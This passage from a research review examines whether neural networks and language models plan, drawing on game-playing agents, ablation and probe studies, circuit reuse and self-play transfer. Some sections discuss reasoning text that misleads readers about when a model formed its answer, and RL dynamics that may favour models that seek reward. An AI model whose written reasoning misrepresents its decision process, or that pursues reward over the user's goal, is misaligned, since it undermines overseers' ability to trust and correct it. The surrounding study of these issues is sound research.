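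On average, the models' deepest lines ran between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated that human players look 4 to 6 moves ahead, but it inferred this from their choices instead of reading it from text. More written search was associated with more wins. At a higher reasoning setting, one model, GPT-OSS-120B, produced larger search trees and won more often. But across models, the number of first moves considered predicted success, and depth did not improve the prediction.

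Chen and colleagues then compared two explanations of how the models use their trees. Suppose, with invented scores, that move A leads to a position worth 3 points, but the text mentions a reply that reduces it to −2. Move B leads to a position worth 1, and the best reply reduces it to 0. A player who uses the whole tree chooses B, while a short-sighted player, who ignores the replies, chooses A. The short-sighted rule better predicted every model's choices. In the turns where the two rules disagreed and one of them predicted the model's choice, the short-sighted rule was correct 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times.

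To test whether the text causally affected the models' moves, they deleted parts of it and had three of the models choose again. The table shows how often each model's move changed.

| Deleted text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision and everything about the largest rejected option | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
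| The same, but keeping the paragraphs that look one move ahead | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping the deeper paragraphs | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The text clearly affects the move, and the deeper paragraphs add very little when the shallow ones are present. But a shallow paragraph may contain a verdict, such as "this move is safe", that the model reached by first writing out a deeper line. Deleting the deeper line afterwards wouldn't remove its influence on the verdict. A stricter test would delete the deeper line as soon as the model had written it, then have the model write the rest again.

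The first two models also chose the same move in more than 60% of turns when no text about that move remained. They may have relied on their opening survey of the board, or worked out the move in their forward passes. Someone who reads only the text can therefore overestimate a model's planning by counting lines the model ignores, or underestimate it by missing any planning in the forward passes.

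### When the answer takes shape

Studies of exam questions and calculations have compared when a model forms its answer with when the answer appears in its text. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that the gap depends on the difficulty of the question. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, probes could read the final answer from the activations well before the model committed to it in the text. On GPQA-D, a set of harder science questions, the answer emerged gradually in the activations and the text together. Written reasoning thus seems to contribute more to the answer when the model can't answer at once.

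Backtracking in the text may also be a poor sign of real reconsideration. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that the probability of the final answer typically jumps after one decisive step. The text after that step often includes doubts and checks, but they hardly change the probability. Stopping at the decisive step shortened the text by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found similar mismatches in nine open models, most often because the text continued after the answer had formed. It also notes that reasoning can improve accuracy while misleading readers about when the model reached its answer.

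A probe may read an answer before the model has settled on it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) elicited the answer directly at successive points in written calculations and found that it usually became reliably correct only near the end. Probes alone can therefore overstate how performative the reasoning is.

Some models can switch from one answer to another before writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model with 3.5 billion parameters that runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, much as the Sokoban network runs several ticks before a move. On multiple-choice questions, the model spread its probability over several answers, then favoured one, and in 32% of cases later switched to another. When the researchers made the wrong options obviously unrelated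 to the question, its exploration was 54% shorter. This resembles search, but the model only had to choose between listed answers, not predict the results of actions.

### From planned words to planned outcomes

A model that plans to end a line with "rabbit" has to anticipate only its own words. To get a box onto a target or repair a program, it has to predict how the puzzle or program will respond to its actions. The rhyme experiments don't test whether a model can do that. They do show that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen-3 14B choose some words for the sake of later ones, so a network trained to predict the next token can do more than improvise.

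Even this could reflect learned associations between words and their usual surroundings. To help find out, a prompt could describe an invented dialect in which "an" comes before consonants and "a" before vowels. If a model works out the article from the planned noun and the stated rule, its "accountant" features should now promote "a". If they still promote "an", the model has learned a connection that suits ordinary English, like the agent in the grid that kept stepping to the right even after the step had doubled in length.

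Most of the models in these studies are small by current standards, and planning increased with size in several of the studies. The rarity of long-range planning in Qwen-3 14B is therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Those models probably rely heavily on written reasoning to plan towards outcomes, since GPT-6 Astra did much worse in unfamiliar games when the harness discarded its reasoning between moves. But Chen and colleagues had to leave the proprietary models in their tournament out of the deletion tests because those models return only summaries of their reasoning, so outside researchers can't yet run these tests on the models that plan best.

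## Whether one planning mechanism serves several tasks

A language model can use the same weights to write a rhyme, a program and a plan for stacking blocks. Those weights may still contain a separate planning routine for each kind of task.

Only mechanism reuse, where the same components do the planning in different tasks within one network, shows that a network's planner works for more than one task. Researchers sometimes find that separately trained networks have learned similar algorithms, but this doesn't show that any of those networks can use its algorithm for other tasks. They also find transfer, where training on one task improves a network's performance on another. The improvement may come from better planning, but it may also come from more careful reading or from learning to give answers in the required form.

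A lack of transfer between tasks doesn't rule out a shared planning mechanism. If training on Blocksworld mostly teaches a model to read descriptions of blocks, that training won't help it solve mazes, even if the model uses the same planner for both tasks.

### An experiment that would show reuse

Suppose a language model can solve small Blocksworld problems and plan a van's deliveries. It answers without written reasoning, so any planning has to happen in its activations. Researchers use activation patching to find the components that matter for planning in Blocksworld, then ablate them and measure how much worse the model gets at planning deliveries.

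A lower delivery score isn't enough to show reuse, because the ablation may have damaged the model's reading or memory. Each planning task needs a control task that is equally hard but requires no planning. For example, the model could receive a finished plan and work out where every block or parcel ends up. This task has the same words, the same rules and about as many steps, but no choices. The researchers would adjust the size of the problems until the model solved about 80% of them in each task, since a drop from 80% is hard to compare with a drop from 99%.

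The table gives invented results for this experiment, as percentages of problems solved.

| Invented result | Blocksworld planning | Blocksworld control | Delivery planning | Delivery control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ablation | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| After: shared planning mechanism | 35 | 78 | 40 | 77 |
| After: separate mechanisms | 35 | 78 | 78 | 79 |
| After: general damage | 35 | 37 | 40 | 41 |

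For each domain, the researchers would calculate

extra loss = loss in the planning task − loss in its control task.

With a shared mechanism, the extra loss for deliveries is 40 − 3 = 37 points. With either separate mechanisms or general damage, it is only 1 point. Those two cases differ in the extra loss for Blocksworld, which is 43 points with separate mechanisms and 2 with general damage. With 400 problems in each task, chance would typically shift an extra loss by about 4 points, so 37 would be a clear result and 5 would not.

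The control task, following a finished plan, still requires predicting what each action does, which is part of planning. If both domains use the same components for these predictions, ablating them could lower all four scores and look like general damage. A further control that needs no prediction, such as counting the blocks in the description, would help because its score should stay near 80% in that case.

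A model may also have backup components that take over in one of the tasks, which would make a shared mechanism look like two separate ones. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment in the other direction, starting with the components that matter for deliveries. They should also ablate the same number of randomly chosen components for comparison.

### Moving a plan from one task to another

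An ablation can show that both tasks need certain components, but not that the components do the same job in both. To test whether they do, researchers could use problems in which the model chooses between two first actions, one of which leads to a dead end three steps later. They would train a probe on Blocksworld to identify which action fails, then apply it unchanged to the delivery problems. If it still worked, the model would represent the dead end in a similar way in both domains.

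The researchers could then copy the relevant activations from a Blocksworld problem where the first option fails into a delivery problem where the second one fails. If the model uses the same representation of a dead end in both tasks, it should now choose the wrong delivery option. Copying from a Blocksworld problem where the second option fails should not change its choice.

The copied activations might carry only the answer "second option" rather than the prediction that the first option fails. Researchers could check this by sometimes asking which delivery option works and sometimes which one fails. A copied prediction would lead the model to answer "second" when asked which works and "first" when asked which fails, whereas a copied answer would push it towards "second" both times.

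Such a transplant is easiest between problems that have the same structure but different wording. Success there would show that the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject matter, but not that it can handle different rules.

The networks whose planning researchers understand best can't take this test, because the Sokoban agents play only Sokoban and Leela plays only chess.

### Similar planning in separate networks

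Most of the evidence from game-playing agents is about similar algorithms. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers on Sokoban and looked for the kind of plan they had found in their DRC(3,3) agent. The ResNet has no memory between moves, so it has to work out its plan in a single forward pass. Probes predicted future box pushes most accurately at about layer 10 and the agent's own moves most accurately at about layer 16. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then how the agent has to move. The DRC(3,3) network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed also derives the agent's path from the paths of the boxes.

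In one level, the plan in the ResNet's early layers sent two boxes to the same target, and the plan in later layers sent one of them to a target further away. Plans decoded for four levels were successful by layer ten in two of them. Steering also worked after the researchers multiplied the probes' vectors by four. Steering was very effective at the first layer, although the probes decoded the plan better at later layers.

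They found a similar mismatch in a DRC with nine layers that runs only once per move. In layers 6 to 8, probes could read the network's plans for the boxes, but editing those plans worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8. Transplanting a plan from one task to another could therefore fail if the plan were put in the wrong layer, even if both tasks used the same mechanism.

The similarity between these networks is not very surprising, because they learned the same game by the same training method and all compute their representations of the board from small patches of neighbouring squares. This similarity, like the matching kernels in Sokoban networks with different starting weights, suggests that this way of planning suits Sokoban and is easy for such networks to learn.

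The Mini PacMan agent is a better test of whether similar planning emerges in another game. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on 13-by-13 mazes where the agent must eat all the food while ghosts chase it. For 20 turns after it eats a pill, the ghosts flee and it can eat them.

The Sokoban probe that predicts the agent's path with no time limit found little in this network. After some experimentation, the researchers found that probes could predict, from the activations for a single square, whether the agent would visit it within the next 16 steps. Probes for the direction of each visit worked much better when they also used the neighbouring squares' activations.

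The decoded squares tended to form connected paths, often leading to a pill or to a ghost the agent could eat. The agent seemed to revise large parts of its plan more actively than the Sokoban agent did, and to consider several plans at once. A shorter horizon makes sense in this game because the ghosts' movements would soon make a plan for the whole episode out of date.

These results are preliminary. The researchers tried several labels before one worked, the probes scored fairly low, and decoding a path with a probe doesn't show that the agent acts on it. A heuristic agent that always ran towards the nearest pill would also have a predictable path. Still, the results suggest that the same design can learn some form of planning in both games, though in separate networks.

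In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) studied a task less like a board game. They trained recurrent agents to explore, remember patches of food and survive in a simulated landscape. They report that the agents developed implicit planning without a built-in planner. This again shows what training can produce in a separate network.

Bush and colleagues call the Sokoban agent's algorithm domain-specific because few environments have starting points for a bidirectional search as obvious as boxes and targets. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Showing that it can would not establish that one planning mechanism serves several tasks if researchers had to train a new network for each environment.

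A good next step would be to train one DRC on both Sokoban and Mini PacMan. The two games differ in their goals and most of their rules, but in both the agent moves one square at a time and can't walk through walls. The network might therefore use the same kernels to extend the agent's path in both games, and separate ones for boxes and ghosts. Researchers could ablate the kernels that extend the agent's path in Sokoban and measure the extra loss in Mini PacMan. They would have to train their probes on a common label, such as the next 16 steps, because the usual Sokoban probe could fail in Mini PacMan even if the mechanism were the same.

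Finding reuse in this network would be real progress, though the shared planner might still work only on grids.

### Language tasks that use the same attention heads

Researchers have shown that some components of language models serve more than one task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the names task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were together and that Robert gave a ring to somebody, and it should continue with "Matthew". In the colours task, it reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and should give the pencil's colour.

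The researchers worked backwards from the answer, replacing the outputs of attention heads to see which heads mattered. In both tasks, some heads detect the repeated word, "Robert" or "pencil", and others, called mover heads, copy the answer from earlier in the text. Between these steps, "inhibition heads" in the names task steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while other heads in the colours task steer them towards the colour of the right object.

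The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads in total, and 25 of these (78%) belong to both. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share only about two. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap, since in a smaller GPT-2 model the circuit for finding a greater number shares essentially no heads with the names circuit.

The strongest evidence comes from an attempt to repair the colours circuit. GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they acted on both the right and wrong colours. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the names circuit.

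The 93.7% doesn't measure the model's unaided ability, because the researchers controlled part of the circuit. But they used what they had learned about one task to predict the effect of a change in another, which is much more convincing evidence of reuse than a list of shared heads. The same method could test whether tasks share a planner. Neither of these tasks requires planning, though, since the model only has to select a word and copy it.

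Later work reports more limited reuse. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites Nainani and colleagues (2024), who found that the names circuit still operates when the prompt is reworded, but with additional connections. It also cites de Varda and colleagues (2026), who studied whether overlap between circuits predicts a model's accuracy when the same arithmetic is written in digits and in words.

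The paper's experiments select attention heads on a symbolic version of a task and test them on a version in ordinary language. The results show partial reuse, but both versions require a yes-or-no answer, so the heads may be combining evidence in both versions or only helping to produce the answer. The same ambiguity could arise with two planning tasks if both require a numbered list of actions, so the control tasks should require one too.

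A network can reuse heuristics across tasks as easily as it can reuse an algorithm, so shared components are not enough to show general planning. The neurons that implement arithmetic heuristics, for example, work for sums, word problems and code. A planning mechanism may also be missing from some tasks that seem to need it. Even within chess, different heads in Leela matter for different types of puzzle.

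*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* comes closest to comparing planning mechanisms across tasks within one language model. Its tasks include choosing between "a" and "an", "is" and "are", and the Spanish articles "el" and "la". The features that matter seem to represent the planned word itself, whether or not the model is planning. In the Spanish task, they also respond to the word in English, although English nouns have no grammatical gender. Removing the features for "accountant" might make a model write the wrong article before that word, but there is no reason to expect it to affect the model's choice between "is" and "are".

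These features therefore hold the content of a plan, and a general planner would have to be in the connections that use this content to choose earlier words. The paper concludes that the models don't use one circuit for all the tasks, which is evidence against a single planner for words. But the tasks are small and involve different rules of grammar, so this finding doesn't rule out a shared mechanism for planning the results of actions.

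### Training on games and testing on mathematics

If a language model had a general planner, training it on games might improve that planner and so help with other problems. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. Each model played against itself, earning a reward for winning and an equal penalty for losing. They then tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and two broader sets of exam questions, none of which they had used in training.

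Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it to imitate a stronger model's play in 25,000 games raised the average only to 39.7%. Training against random moves made the model worse, and training against a fixed language model helped less than self-play, so not just any reward would have produced the gain.

Better planning is only one possible explanation for the gains. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, so the other two games added little. In Kuhn poker, a player sees one card and makes at most two simple decisions, which leaves little to plan. The gains were much smaller in models that had already learned to follow instructions or to reason in writing. The average rose from 23.9% to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 60.4% to 61.8% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Much of what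 the base model learned may have been an orderly way of answering that the other two models already had.

Results from games support this suspicion. The table shows how often several models beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of the specialists had trained on the last three games.

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
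| Instruction-trained model | 52.7% | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 56.6% | 28.1% | 97.6% | 79.9% |
| Poker specialist | 31.0% | 27.7% | 98.8% | 81.6% |
| Negotiation specialist | 27.7% | 26.4% | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three games | 54.3% | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |

The base model won fewer tic-tac-toe games than random play, which won 24.5%, probably because it often gave invalid answers. This could also explain why it almost never won at Pig Dice, a game about when to stop rolling a die. The instruction-trained model, which had no self-play training, did nearly as well as the specialists in the new games.

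Liu and colleagues argue that each game develops a different skill, such as spatial reasoning in tic-tac-toe and reasoning about probabilities in poker. In matches between the specialists, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games at Pig Dice and the negotiation specialist 1.1%. But against Gemini, the two did almost equally well at Pig Dice, and in all three new games the specialists were less than three percentage points apart. The large difference in direct matches may therefore reflect how these particular models play each other more than a general skill with probabilities.

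The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to look for patterns of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. Their poker example of case analysis involves a small amount of planning, because the player predicts and compares the results of folding and calling. Their mathematical example tries one value of *n* after another in an equation, without predicting the consequences of an action.

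Another result suggests that writing out reasoning helps benchmark performance. During training, the researchers subtracted from each reward the average result for that role in that game. If the player who starts at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their average benchmark score fell from 44% to 40%.

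To isolate planning, researchers could train one copy of a model to plan in Blocksworld and another to follow finished Blocksworld plans, with the same number of examples and the same answer format. They could then test both copies on delivery problems. If only the first improved, better planning would be a plausible explanation. They could test this explanation by ablating the components that planning training changed most and checking whether the improvement disappeared.

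*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* showed that training a model directly on formal planning problems doesn't always transfer even to a disguised version of the same domain. Later models do far better on disguised problems, but we can't tell from their scores which part of their training caused the improvement.

Some agents transfer what they have learned without planning each time they act. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes VISR, a system that learns a set of skills before it receives any reward. When a new task begins, VISR estimates from a few rewards which features of the world are valuable, then uses the estimates to choose among the actions its existing skills offer. This lets it adapt quickly to a new goal, much as the successor representation let an animal respond to devaluation. But the evidence covers only new rewards under unchanged rules,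 and the paper warns that transfer performance alone doesn't show how an agent acquired the knowledge it transfers.

### Why varied training might favour a shared planner

A planner that serves many tasks has an advantage during training over a trick that serves only one. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a mathematical toy model to examine a similar advantage for "reward-seeking", where a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that reasoning. In the toy model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. Enough diversity can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

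In an invented example, training consists of 1,000 episodes, and a strategy's weight grows by 1% in every episode where it could help. A general strategy starts with a weight of 0.0001 and could help in every episode, so it ends with a weight of about 2.1. Each kind of task also has its own trick, which starts with a weight of 1 but could help only in that kind of task.

| Kinds of task | Episodes for each trick | Final weight of each trick | Final weight of the general strategy |
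|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 21,000 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

With 100 kinds of task, the general strategy overtakes the tricks, although the total amount of training is the same.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that describes quantitatively why some of a model's traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

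Training across varied environments could strengthen planning, as it did search in the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues. But careful reading and arithmetic are also useful in many environments, so varied training may strengthen them without producing a general planner. Reward-seeking is also a different trait from planning, since a model could plan well towards whatever goal the user gives it without seeking reward, or seek reward by following simple heuristics about what graders score highly.

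The argument also assumes that a network can learn a general strategy that works about as well as domain-specific heuristics. If the network can easily tell its tasks apart, it may instead learn a separate policy for each. Varied training can also make a network less reliable, as it did when Knutson and colleagues added loops to their training mazes.

Agents trained on millions of games can play new games made from the same building blocks without further training. The variety may have favoured general strategies, or the agents may be combining many separate skills in new ways. To test this, researchers could train copies of one network on 2, 10 and 100 games, with the same total computation, and run the ablation experiment on two games that all the copies had learned. If variety favours a shared planner, removing the components that plan in one game should cause a larger extra loss in the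 other as the number of training games grows.
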